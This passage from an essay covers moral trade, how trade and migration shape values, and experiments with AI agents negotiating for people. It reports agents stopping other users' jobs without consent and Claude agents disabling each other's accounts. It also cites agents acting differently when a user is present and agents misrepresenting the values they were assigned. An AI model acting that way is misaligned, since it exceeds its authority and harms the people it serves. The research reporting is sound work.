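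This is compatible with the finding that values diverged, because the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the share of people who say yes rises from 70 to 95 per cent in one country and from 60 to 75 per cent in another. The gap between the countries doubles, but the chance that two people, one from each country, disagree falls from 46 to 27.5 per cent, because both countries are now closer to unanimous. The choice of countries also matters, since 20 of the 31 were European and neighbours have tended to grow more alike.

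Pairs of countries whose trade grew faster also converged more in their values. Maystre and colleagues estimate that when trade between two countries doubled relative to the size of their economies, the distance between their values fell by about 0.17 percentage points. That is about a third of the average fall over the decade, but only about 8 per cent of a standard deviation.

Comparing each pair of countries with itself over time rules out explanations that don't change, such as a shared border or a colonial past. Maystre and colleagues also controlled for worldwide trends and for changes in migration, phone calls, internet access, income gaps, trade with other countries and disagreement within each country. They could not rule out other changes specific to a pair. If two governments become friendlier, for example, trade and cultural exchange may both grow.

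The working-paper version of *Product-Based Cultural Change* tried to deal with this by using an instrumental variable, something that affects trade but should affect values only through trade. It covered 79 countries and estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in trade reduces cultural distance by 0.43 standard deviations. The published article describes its results only as correlations and refers readers to the working paper for the fuller analysis.

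### How goods might spread values

Maystre and colleagues suggest that people buy films, clothes, cars and food partly for what these things symbolise. In their model, each person belongs to one of two cultural types and prefers goods that suit it, and companies design each product for one type or the other. When two countries open their markets to each other, companies have more reason to make goods for the type that both countries share, and life becomes a little better for people of that type.

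The change reaches people's values through their children. Parents judge their children's lives by their own tastes, so they make an effort to pass those tastes on. If this fails, the child copies a random adult. Let *q* be the share of people with the global type, and let *g* and *l* be the chances that global and local parents succeed in passing on their own type. In each generation, *q* changes by

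*q*(1 − *q*)(*g* − *l*).

If the population is evenly divided, and global parents succeed 30 per cent of the time and local parents 20 per cent, the global share rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent in one generation. A larger global share gives companies a reason to make more global goods, which strengthens the effect. But parents in a small minority try harder, because a child who copies a random adult will probably leave the group, and so minority values can last a long time.

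The model also implies that a temporary opening to trade can have permanent effects. A country that does not trade might settle into either of two stable mixtures of types. Free trade can push it from one to the other, and it may stay there even if trade stops.

The evidence fits this account fairly well. Trade in differentiated goods, such as cars and clothes, was more strongly linked to convergence than trade in uniform goods, such as raw materials. In an interview with the Global Network for Advanced Management (2015), Olivier said the effect was larger among younger people. But uniform goods shouldn't spread values at all in this model, and they had a statistically significant effect on the 30-question measure. That effect disappeared on a narrower measure with 10 questions.

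Trade is also hard to separate from media, since films and books are traded goods. On the 30-question measure, pairs of countries where more people had internet access also grew closer, regardless of changes in their trade.

### Stricter tests

*Migration and Cultural Change* (Rapoport, Sardoschau and Silve, 2022) used surveys from 1981 to 2014. The effect of trade disappeared when the analysis controlled for anything that changed a country's relations with all other countries at once.

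This might happen with Poland, for example, where trade with Western Europe grew quickly after the end of communism while politics, media and schools were all changing. Someone comparing Poland and Germany in 1990 and 2000 could credit trade with changes that had other causes. Eight of the 31 countries in Maystre and colleagues' sample were European countries that had just left communism.

The stricter test may also remove some of trade's real effect. If trade draws a country towards one global culture, the country will become more like many others at once, and the test discounts such changes. Rapoport and colleagues also didn't separate trade in cars from trade in raw materials. Their result is a good reason to doubt that trading with a particular partner makes the two countries more alike, but a weaker reason to doubt that trade in general changes values.

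Trade may also make values more similar only between countries that already have something in common. Surveys of nearly 100 countries between 1989 and 2014 show that trading partners had more similar attitudes to trust, tolerance and control over one's life, but only in the half of pairs with more common ground in religion, law, ancestry or migration. This compares different pairs of countries, so older ties could explain part of the pattern. But if trade does have this limited effect, it would help explain how regions could become more alike while the world diverged.

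In the stricter test, migration was more clearly linked to convergence than trade was. Rapoport and colleagues found that, on two of their three measures of similarity, countries grew more alike after migration between them increased. Most of the influence seems to run from the new country to the old one, as migrants pass on what they have learned to family and friends. The effect was clearer after five or ten years than immediately, and stronger between countries with more travel and phone calls between them.

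*Bridging the Gulf* (Gaikwad, Hanson and Toth, 2025) studied individual migrants. Two years after a migration programme began, people in the treatment group were more accepting of other ethnic, cultural and national groups, and the change seemed to come from contact with people abroad. But greater tolerance could help different values coexist instead of making them more alike.

Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Rapoport and colleagues note that in an earlier model by Olivier and others, trade made countries less alike because each specialised in its own culture. In the model by Zanaj, Litina and Thill (2025, *Economics of Cultural Change*), people choose how much to mix with other groups and whether to switch groups. The groups can merge, live side by side and interact, or separate completely, depending on how open parents raise their children to be.

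### Trade agreements with moral terms

Some trade agreements try to change the other side's behaviour directly. Pelc argues that many of them contain moral trades. As long as Norwegians care only about conditions in Norway, Norway can import cheap goods that Brazilians make under lower labour standards. If Norwegians start to care about Brazilian workers, perhaps because trade has connected them, the two countries can make a new kind of deal, in which Norway opens its market further if Brazil raises its standards. Agreements can include environmental protection and human rights in the same way.

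Critics usually object that such terms are disguised protectionism, because higher standards make goods from poor countries more expensive and so help the companies that compete with them. Pelc thinks protectionism leaves too much unexplained, and cites European Union rules on deforestation and on abuses in companies' supply chains as signs of real moral concern. One test would be whether a rich country would still want the standards if they didn't reduce imports.

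Several of Pelc's examples are laws that the EU passed on its own, so they are not exchanges in the ordinary sense. Giving exporters extra market access in return for higher standards is an offer, but taking away access they already have unless they comply is closer to a threat, even if the cause is good.

Pelc defines moral trade more narrowly than Ord, requiring that each party care how the other behaves. Suppose a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can keep their holy days. This seems to be a moral trade on Ord's definition but not on Pelc's, since neither cares how the other worships. On Pelc's view, each party to a moral trade would prefer that the other share its beliefs, and accepts the deal as a substitute.

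Pelc also describes a limited kind of convergence that a deal alone can produce. In an arrangement like the Amazon Fund, payments can continue until both countries put the same price on saving one more hectare of forest, which Pelc calls "moral price equalization". But the countries may still disagree about how much the whole forest is worth, just as two people who have finished swapping raspberries for blueberries still have different tastes.

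Pelc expects countries to put more similar prices on moral goods as their incomes become more alike. The comparison of attitudes to homosexuality in Canada and Hong Kong is a reason for caution, though these attitudes may develop differently from attitudes to labour or the environment.

A country can raise its standards to gain market access without its people changing what they value. If it keeps those standards at some cost after its trading partner stops insisting on them, its people have probably come to believe in them.

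### From obedience to belief

The Mormon Church's abandonment of polygamy shows how large such a change can be. According to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *The Manifesto and the End of Plural Marriage* (2016), members had seen polygamy as a commandment from God for half a century. Many went into hiding to avoid arrest, and one president of the Church died in hiding. The historian Edward Leo Lyman, in *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)*, considers the turning point to be an 1890 Supreme Court decision upholding an Idaho law that took the vote away from Mormons who merely believed in the doctrine. The Church also faced the loss of its temples, according to History.com's *The Mormon Church officially renounces polygamy* (2009).

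The declaration that followed promised obedience to American law but did not say that polygamy was wrong. Utah History to Go's *The History of Polygamy* quotes the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, advising members to avoid "any marriages forbidden by the law of the land". This left open what members could do in other countries, such as Mexico, where some had settled. Obeying also brought rewards. The B. H. Roberts Foundation's *Gospel Topics essay from the Church discusses post-Manifesto polygamy* describes how prosecutions declined, the US president granted an amnesty in 1893, and Utah became a state three years later with a constitution that banned polygamy.

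By 2011, belief had changed as well. Choate-Nielsen reports a survey of 1,019 Mormons in which 86 per cent called polygamy morally wrong. Fewer said the same of abortion (74 per cent) or sex between unmarried adults (79 per cent), according to Religion News Service. Mormons had come to view polygamy much as other Americans did. Gallup found in 2012 that only 11 per cent of all Americans considered it morally acceptable.

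Nobody in the 2011 survey had been an adult in 1890, so the figures don't show that anyone was pressured into a new belief. Children may have grown up with the new rule and accepted it. People who still believed in polygamy could also leave for breakaway groups that practised it, and their departure would have changed the average view in the Church without changing anyone's mind. Either way, the community came to reject a practice it had defended as God's will.

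This is mainly evidence about coercion. Much of what the government offered in return was relief from penalties it had imposed itself. Forethought's other examples are similar. They include countries that abolished slavery under British pressure, peoples who changed religion after conquest, and the spread of democratic values in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. These cases suggest that people can come to believe in what others once forced them to do. They don't show that a voluntary exchange between equals would have the same effect, and the data on trade suggest that any such effect is much smaller.

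### Agents that can fix their values

An AI-assisted agent that could fix its values permanently might keep to a compromise for centuries without ever coming to prefer it. If the Mormons of 1890 could have fixed their own values and their children's, they might have obeyed the law for generations and returned to polygamy as soon as it was safe. A partner who wanted a lasting change would have to keep enforcing the deal or insist that the agent rewrite its values as part of the bargain.

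Today's language models lack this kind of stability, since the rates at which they trade one outcome for another can shift with the context. People who use AI advisers may still gain some of it. Forethought suggests that many will want advice that takes their starting beliefs for granted, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. A person could then meet persuasive people from other cultures every day and have an adviser answer every argument those people made.

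AI could also remove some of the contact through which values seem to spread. Migrants change values in their home countries by living abroad and talking to their families, and goods may change the values of people who see a way of life in them. Two communities whose AI agents exchanged only energy and raw materials might trade for a century without their members ever meeting.

Forethought gives further reasons not to assume that past convergence will continue. People agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any goal, so deeper disagreements may appear only when everyone has plenty. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. With AI help, people could reflect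 much more, and some might redesign their own minds in the process.

The ability to fix values might nevertheless lead to more trade. Some communities limit their dealings with outsiders because they fear their children will adopt outsiders' ways. In Maystre and colleagues' model, even a brief opening can have permanent effects. A community that could be sure of keeping its ideals would have less reason to stay closed.

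## Experiments with AI agents that bargain for others

Human negotiators represented the countries in the historical data. Researchers have begun to test AI agents in that role, usually in bargaining over prices, sometimes over shared resources, and almost never over moral questions.

### Bargaining over prices

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and each faced every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. They bargained over the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and over a lease and a job offer, where both sides could gain by conceding what mattered less to them.

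Agents with friendlier instructions reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, they also earned more points and created more joint value for the two sides. When they reached a deal, though, friendly agents earned less than others, while forceful agents earned more but created less joint value. The best overall instructions made the agent prepare at length by working out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities. That agent created more joint value than almost all its rivals.

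Agents seem much worse at finding joint gains without such help. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could read the other side's preferences accurately but didn't reliably use them to get better terms. Opening offers largely determined the final deals. This is a problem for the compromises Tomasik describes, in which each side first gives up what it cares about least, because an agent may know what that is and still fail to offer it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which tested bargaining over supply contracts, found that more capable models captured more of the possible joint gains and were better at avoiding deals worse than no deal.

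An agent also has to find a good partner. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. When a perfect search tool gave each customer's agent the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse with an ordinary search tool, and worse still with longer lists of results. Showing Claude Sonnet 4 a hundred results instead of three reduced customers' total gains by 65 per cent.

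The agents also took the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time. If today's agents still do this, a market in moral trades would match people with whoever replied fastest. Success in one-to-one talks may not carry over to markets. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports that a negotiator trained only on isolated negotiations found far fewer partners when it had to compete with other agents for them.

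### Do stronger models win better terms?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that bargained for real people over their own belongings. In December 2025, the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, each with $100 to spend, then traded without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

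Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one set of deals was real. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. One person sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

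The Nash bargaining solution has no place for this kind of advantage, since swapping the models changed neither the parties' utilities nor their fallbacks.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. That sample is too small to show that people can't tell the difference, but the fairness ratings suggest that someone looking only at individual deals would probably miss it.

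Newer tests still find a gap between models. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) scored 18 models on how well they bargained with suppliers. The models scored from 0.596 to 0.811, where accepting the opening price would score 0.50. In the 1,049 games of *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), the result depended more on the model that held the resource than on the model that asked for it. A group with a lot to lose therefore has strong reason to want a good agent.

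Instructions had less effect in Project Deal than in the competition. Employees who asked their agents to bargain aggressively didn't get significantly better prices, once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. They had given these instructions in a short interview, whereas the competitors had tested and revised theirs. Supervision may matter too. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that agents won larger payouts when a simulated user was present.

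One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent matched his taste but didn't account for how little a second one would add. An agent bargaining over someone's ideals would need information about how much more of each thing that person still wants, since this determines which trades are worth making.

### One AI that hears both sides

People often miss deals that would benefit both sides because they hide what they want. A buyer who urgently needs a web address won't admit it while the seller can still raise the price. In 1985, the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa suggested that the two sides first make a deal and then let a neutral expert look for a better one.

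Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tried this with an AI model as the expert. They had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a fictional web address. In one group, after each pair agreed, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed the two sides separately and proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted. By then the pair had settled the price, so the buyer could safely reveal the deadline.

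Both sides accepted the new deal in 65 of 75 pairs. The new deal kept the original price in 73 of the 75 and mostly added terms about payment, timing and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 pairs had written any such terms themselves. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the group without the AI.

Some of that difference may come from the attention people got in the interview, since the other group had nothing similar. Nobody had to carry out the new terms either, so people risked little by accepting them. But the high rate of acceptance is encouraging. In an earlier online system, where the parties had to reopen talks themselves, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it.

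The experiment also weakens one of Dai's reasons for expecting AIs to merge, that separate parties miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. One AI learned about both sides' interests without taking control of anything, and each side could refuse its proposal. The two sides only had to trust it to keep their secrets and treat them fairly.

People may want to keep this kind of control even when they would do better without it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) let people bargain with help from an AI adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. According to Yang and Nyarko's summary, participants preferred the adviser but did better with the delegate.

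### One agent each or one agent for everyone

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared separate agents with a single shared agent. They wrote 77 scenarios in which several simulated users needed the same limited resource. In one arrangement, a coordinator received all the requests and acted for everyone. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. The researchers tested five models that were recent in 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not test every model in every setting.

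There were four settings. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, they needed almost three times the budget. In the second, four programmers needed to test and merge their code before a release, but there was time for only some of it. In the third, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, so booking one meant moving somebody else's. In the last, groups shared a food order or travel booking, and one member had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

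The table gives results for two of the models. For the computing and software settings, the figures are percentages of the best possible total value. For the clinic, they show how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
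| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the food and travel setting, the coordinator met the particular request about twice as often as separate agents did. But when each patient gave the clinic all the important facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Terra's separate agents succeeded 89.6 per cent of the time and its coordinator 89.9 per cent.

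### Why the separate agents did worse

Many agents in the larger computing teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Teams also used much of their budget on jobs they didn't finish.

The GPT and Qwen agents helped themselves at others' expense, stopping or cutting back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A group can therefore produce more in total while its members have less say over their own work.

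In the food and travel setting, much of the problem was poor timing. The agent placing the order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when it paid. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when rerun without it.

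More communication didn't always help. Opus 5's clinic agents succeeded 81 per cent of the time when they couldn't message each other and relied on shared patient notes, compared with about 70 per cent when they could message each other.

Separate agents could catch up with the coordinator when they had clear priorities. In the computing setting, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but the largest teams still did not. In the software setting, teams reached 97 per cent when a lead and all the agents knew the release manager's priorities and which piece of code to drop. Clinic agents with stricter booking instructions reached 95.3 per cent with Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent with Sonnet 5. These results were better than those of the coordinators in the table, which hadn't been given the stricter instructions.

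So users could keep their own agents and still get most of the benefits of a coordinator, as long as the agents followed a common set of priorities. This is similar to Oesterheld's proposal that separate agents all maximise the same weighted sum. The agents would remain separate decision-makers, but they may all decide by the same standard.

### Why this doesn't test a merger

*Worse Together* is the closest available test of how separate bargaining compares with a single agent, because it changes the number of agents while keeping the users, their requests and the resource limits the same. But the coordinator differs from a merged agent in several ways.

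Nobody agreed to appoint it, and unlike the parties to a merger, the simulated users couldn't refuse it. The main results measured how well the group did overall, which can improve even if one member gets nothing.

In the computing setting, the score was a weighted sum of the value of users' jobs, much like a merged utility function. But Paliskara and colleagues set the weights themselves, according to each user's priority, and didn't show the agents the numbers.

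This kind of score can make fair bargaining look like failure. Suppose two users each need the whole budget, and one user's job counts for 3 points and the other's for 1. A coordinator that always does the first job scores 3. Two agents that decide by a fair coin toss score 2 on average, or 67 per cent of the maximum, though they waste nothing. This probably doesn't explain most of the gap in the experiment, given how much work the teams left unfinished, but it means the gap doesn't measure only waste.

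The coordinator also had all the information, so its advantage may come from having more information as well as from being a single decision-maker. Yang and Nyarko's neutral AI also had more information, but it was not a single decision-maker.

Finally, the users disagreed very little about what was good. They wanted their own jobs done or appointments booked, but none thought the others' goals were worthless or wrong. They also kept their own goals and, unlike the founders of a merged agent, could have gone back to separate agents the next day.

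### When agents are too similar, or openly opposed

Having many agents doesn't guarantee many independent decisions. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine copies of one model each had to send a job to one of two services. The larger could complete six jobs and the smaller could complete two. Given identical instructions and the same evidence that the larger service was working, all nine copies of Anthropic's Haiku model chose it in each of 24 trials. They completed six jobs each time, but would have completed eight if two of them had chosen the smaller service.

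In a test for Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three Claude agents with incompatible instructions worked on the same software without knowing about each other. They began disabling each other's accounts, according to *When AI Agents Clash*, an article on the website Techstrong.ai. Their goals concerned software, but agents acting for people with opposed ideals might also mistake each other's work for sabotage.

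### Bargaining over moral ends

There seems to be no published experiment in which AI agents made moral trades for people who disagreed. A few studies come close by giving agents opposed values or asking models to settle moral disputes.

*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains models with 25 pairs of characters whose values conflict. One character might always want the cheapest option or insist on traditional methods. An AI judge counts a conversation as successful only if both agents accept the same plan. Two agents that agreed to follow separate plans would presumably fail. Such training could teach AI delegates to look for a blended solution even when their users would prefer to divide the resources and keep their own plans.

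Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models debate 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit and decide who was to blame. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When models disagreed at first but later reached the same verdict, the values they mentioned became 30 to 60 per cent more similar, compared with 6 to 17 per cent when they never agreed.

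Models that now blame the same person would naturally give similar reasons, so this may not be convergence. The measure is also imprecise. The AI that labelled the values agreed only moderately with a human reader of the same answers, with an overlap of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models in the debates gave the same verdict, their overlap was about 0.4 to 0.5.

The compromises were often one-sided. When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1 per cent of disputes, while the other two changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 became much more likely to follow the others. If delegates behaved like this, the choice of model and the order of speaking could decide whose moral view prevailed, even though neither reflects how strongly users hold their views.

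The debating models gave their own verdicts and had no users to represent. They might also have changed some of those verdicts without a debate. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked five GPT-4o agents to reconsider their answers to test questions without showing them what the others thought, and 37 per cent of the answers changed. A study of whether agents' values converge needs a comparison group like this one.

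### Do agents keep their users' values distinct?

The best evidence comes from conversations rather than bargaining. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 agents the backgrounds and values of real World Values Survey respondents. The values fell on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Agents from different cultures discussed topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, in about six conversations each. All the agents in each simulation ran on the same model.

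An AI judge then assessed whether each agent had clearly expressed its assigned values in its first two conversations and whether its values changed later.

| Model | Clearly expressed its assigned values | Values changed later | Moderate on both scales at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 6.6% |

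The share of agents that were moderate on both scales started at 19.8 per cent of the assigned profiles and fell with every model. The share whose values were both traditional and focused on survival rose from 10.3 per cent to between 18.4 and 39.2 per cent, depending on the model. Some rare combinations of values also became more common. The agents therefore didn't all settle on one compromise, but all three models distorted the population in partly the same direction. Giving each side an agent from a different company might not remove that bias.

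The low rates of later change are not very reassuring, because an agent can misrepresent someone consistently from the start. Agents instructed to be persuasive were also much more likely to misrepresent their assigned values. This is worrying for bargaining, where people usually want a persuasive agent.

Leaving out personal details such as age, country and religion seemed to help. In a smaller test of 82 profiles without these details, GPT-4o expressed the assigned values 71 per cent of the time. That test used a different mix of values, so the result isn't fully comparable with the earlier figure, but the models may have relied on stereotypes about people's backgrounds. All these percentages depend on an AI judge, and Atif and colleagues treat them as approximate. The models tested are also well behind the best current ones.

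Copies of one model can also shift each other's answers in a particular moral direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) asked groups of copies to reach a consensus on moral dilemmas and found that the groups gave more utilitarian answers than a single copy did. Someone who opposes utilitarianism would have reason to worry if their agent and everyone else's ran on that model.

How an agent understands its role can also matter. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compared agents that followed users' stated preferences with agents that gave more weight to users' long-term interests. The second approach moved decisions further from what users had said they wanted, especially for conservative and low-income users. An agent that focuses on long-term interests may therefore represent some value systems less faithfully than others.

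*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent gets the right result for its user without breaching duties such as keeping secrets and staying within its authority. It uses disputes over things like refunds and medical bills, where the right result is fairly clear. An agent could pass this kind of loyalty test and still misjudge how much its user would give up to protect a forest.

In a more direct test, people with opposed moral views would each brief an agent, and researchers would compare the deals reached by agents running on the same model with those reached by agents running on different models. Users could say whether their agent had asked for what mattered most to them, and researchers could measure users' values before and after the negotiation.

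### The theory that remains untested

Project Deal supports Shahidi and colleagues' claim that agents can negotiate cheaply, at least for household goods. The other experiments give less support to the idea that cheap negotiation will lead parties to capture all the possible gains from trade, though better models may come closer.

None of the experiments tests Dai's claim that AIs could check a successor's goal once and then safely hand over their resources. They also don't show how agents would bargain over galaxies, whether two moral views have a hybrid good, or how often agents with rival ideals would make threats.

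Researchers could test part of the case for merging by slightly changing the experiment in *Worse Together*. Separate agents could appoint a coordinator, bargain over how much weight it gives each user, and refuse to take part if the terms were bad. This would show whether agents choose to merge when they can, and whether the users with the weakest agents end up with the smallest weights.

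## Arguments about the worth of diverse values

The bargaining models take people's values as given and calculate how much each side gets. They don't address whether the world would lose anything if everyone came to want the same thing. There are several arguments that it would, but they support different kinds of diversity.

### Differences as a source of trade

Victoria and Paul could make a deal because each cared fairly little about what mattered most to the other. Pelc gives a similar example of a vegetarian and a campaigner for open-source software. The vegetarian gives up commercial software for a year, which she hardly minds, and the campaigner gives up meat.

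Such deals depend on people caring about many separate issues, and Pelc worries that political polarisation leaves fewer of them. When people's views on religion, climate change and vaccination all line up with their party, opponents struggle to find anything that one side badly wants and the other would not much mind giving up. To find neutral causes, he searched American opinion data for the views with the weakest links to party, which turned out to concern nature conservation and the health and welfare of people and animals.

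This argument favours diversity in people's values, along with enough independent decision-makers to trade. But it shows only that people who disagree can gain by trading, not that the disagreement itself benefits them. Ord also doubts that moral trade could bring gains on the scale of ordinary trade, which made cities and modern technology possible.

### Pelc's case for agreement

Pelc argues that moral disagreement is a disadvantage even when people can trade perfectly, whereas differences in taste can be beneficial. Suppose two neighbours each pick ten boxes of raspberries and ten of blueberries. If one likes only raspberries and the other only blueberries, they can swap, and each gets twenty boxes of their favourite. If both like only raspberries, each gets ten. So if they could choose their tastes by taking a pill, they should choose different ones.

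Pelc thinks the opposite is true of moral views. The vegetarian would rather the campaigner cared about animals himself, because he would then give up meat without asking for anything in return. The campaigner would likewise prefer her to believe in open-source software. People may want their friends to use the same messaging service for convenience, but people with moral views want agreement because they think those who disagree are wrong. Even after making every possible trade, they would prefer a world in which everyone shared their view.

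Pelc therefore considers moral trade a second-best response to disagreement. He borrows terms from climate policy, calling trade a form of adaptation and reducing disagreement a form of mitigation. A benevolent dictator would first bring people's moral beliefs as close together as possible, then look for issues on which they didn't clash, and finally arrange all the remaining trades.

To show how much trade can achieve, Pelc compares two imaginary populations. Suppose each has 100 people. In the first, each person cares about a single practice that matters to nobody else, and scores one point for each person who follows it. Without trade, each person scores 1. If they can trade without friction, they all agree to follow the 100 practices, and everyone scores 100. This takes 4,950 agreements, one for each pair of people. In the second population, everyone cares about the same practice and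 follows it, so everyone scores 100 without any agreements. Once the first population has traded, total satisfaction is 10,000 in both.

The two totals match only if trade is free, the issues are unrelated, and people don't mind following practices they have no interest in. The table shows how changing these conditions affects each person's score.

| Assumption | 100 separate issues, with trade | One shared issue |
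|---|---|---|
| Practices cost nothing and don't compete | 100 | 100 |
| Each practice a person has no interest in costs them 0.1 | 90.1 | 100 |
| Each person has 100 hours to give, and scores a point for every hour spent on their cause | 100 | 10,000 |

In the last row, 100 separate causes get an average of 100 hours each, whether or not people trade, while a single shared cause gets all 10,000 hours, and everyone values every hour. Pelc mentions in a footnote that consensus may have advantages of scale. These same advantages make moral public goods so valuable, and they could be much larger than the gains from trade. More realistic assumptions therefore strengthen his case for agreement.

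### Who would prefer agreement?

Pelc's claim that moral traders want others to share their views is partly true by definition, since he doesn't count people like the Jewish and Christian colleagues who swap shifts as moral traders. These colleagues are better off because they have different holy days, just as the neighbours are better off because they have different tastes in fruit. Many people's ideals are partly like this, since someone may feel bound by duties to their own family, faith or profession without wanting everyone else to have the same duties. Diversity in that part of people's values helps everyone.

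Victoria does care how Paul behaves, but she might not want him to be just like her. Suppose each earns $50,000. Under their deal, Paul avoids meat and gives $5,000 to the poor, while Victoria gives $500. If Paul came to share all her priorities, he would avoid meat without a deal, but he would give the poor only $100, as she did before the deal. Victoria would go back to giving $100 too, so she would save $400 and the poor would lose $5,300. If she values a dollar for the poor at more than about 8 cents of her own money, she should prefer Paul as he is.

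Pelc could reply that if Paul shared Victoria's moral beliefs but kept his own generosity, he would give the $5,000 to animal charities, which Victoria might like even better. That seems right, though it means Victoria wants Paul to share her beliefs but not her other motives.

A larger problem is that the scores measure only how fully people get what they believe in. If all 100 people share a mistake, each still scores 100. Someone who thinks the consensus could be wrong has a reason to value disagreement, and Pelc's comparison leaves that reason out.

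### Insurance against moral error

If nobody knows which moral view is right, spreading resources across several views hedges against choosing the wrong one. Suppose ten groups each hold a different view, and exactly one view is right. If each group keeps a tenth of the resources, a tenth is certain to go to the right purpose. If all ten adopt one view at random, there is a 10 per cent chance that everything goes to the right purpose and a 90 per cent chance that nothing does.

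If value is linear in resources, dividing the resources and gambling them have the same expected value, 10 per cent of the maximum. If value is the square root of the share used well, dividing them achieves about 32 per cent of the maximum, while the gamble still averages 10 per cent. Dividing the resources is therefore most worthwhile when value saturates on the correct view.

Dividing the resources does much better if people can learn from each other. If half of the nine mistaken groups eventually recognise and adopt the right view, 55 per cent of all resources will go to the right purpose. This can't happen if all ten groups have committed themselves to one view and given up the means to change course.

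Hedging requires different outcomes, because a view that nobody acts on achieves nothing even if it is right. It doesn't require many decision-makers, since a single agent could fund all ten projects. But that agent would also have to judge which projects were succeeding, and one error of judgment could affect them all.

Ord accepts that a trade could make the world worse on the correct moral view, if there is one, but he is fairly optimistic because he expects people's views to cluster near it. Forethought's suggestion that the right view might have only one supporter in a million is much less reassuring. Even if views do cluster as Ord expects, people with similar views may all overlook the same moral consideration.

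### Experiments in living

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for letting people learn in this way in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an unpopular opinion might be right, and that even a wrong one forces other people to understand why they believe what they do. But he thought each side most often has part of the truth. One of his examples was Rousseau, who praised the simple life and attacked the hypocrisy of polite society in the eighteenth century, when educated Europeans admired modern civilisation. Mill considered popular opinion nearer to the truth overall, but he thought Rousseau had noticed things most people had missed.

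This suggests a risk in compromising too early. If two half-right groups had merged their goals in 1750, their successor would have pursued a weighted sum of civilisation and simplicity. They might have found a better view if they had kept arguing.

Mill applied the same reasoning to ways of life. He argued that customs can rest on too little experience, or suit some people and harm others. He concluded that people should be free to try "different experiments of living", so that everyone can see how they turn out. In his view, a free society has as many possible sources of improvement as it has people. This argument supports all three kinds of diversity, because experiments require people with different ideas, the power to act on them, and different results to compare.

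Mill credited Europe's progress to groups that took different paths. Each would have liked to force the others onto its own path, but none succeeded for long. This is a good answer to Pelc, because people may sincerely want everyone to agree with them, but the world may still be better if that doesn't happen. Mill's historical evidence is weak, though, because he contrasted Europe with a caricature of China, which he believed had stood still for thousands of years.

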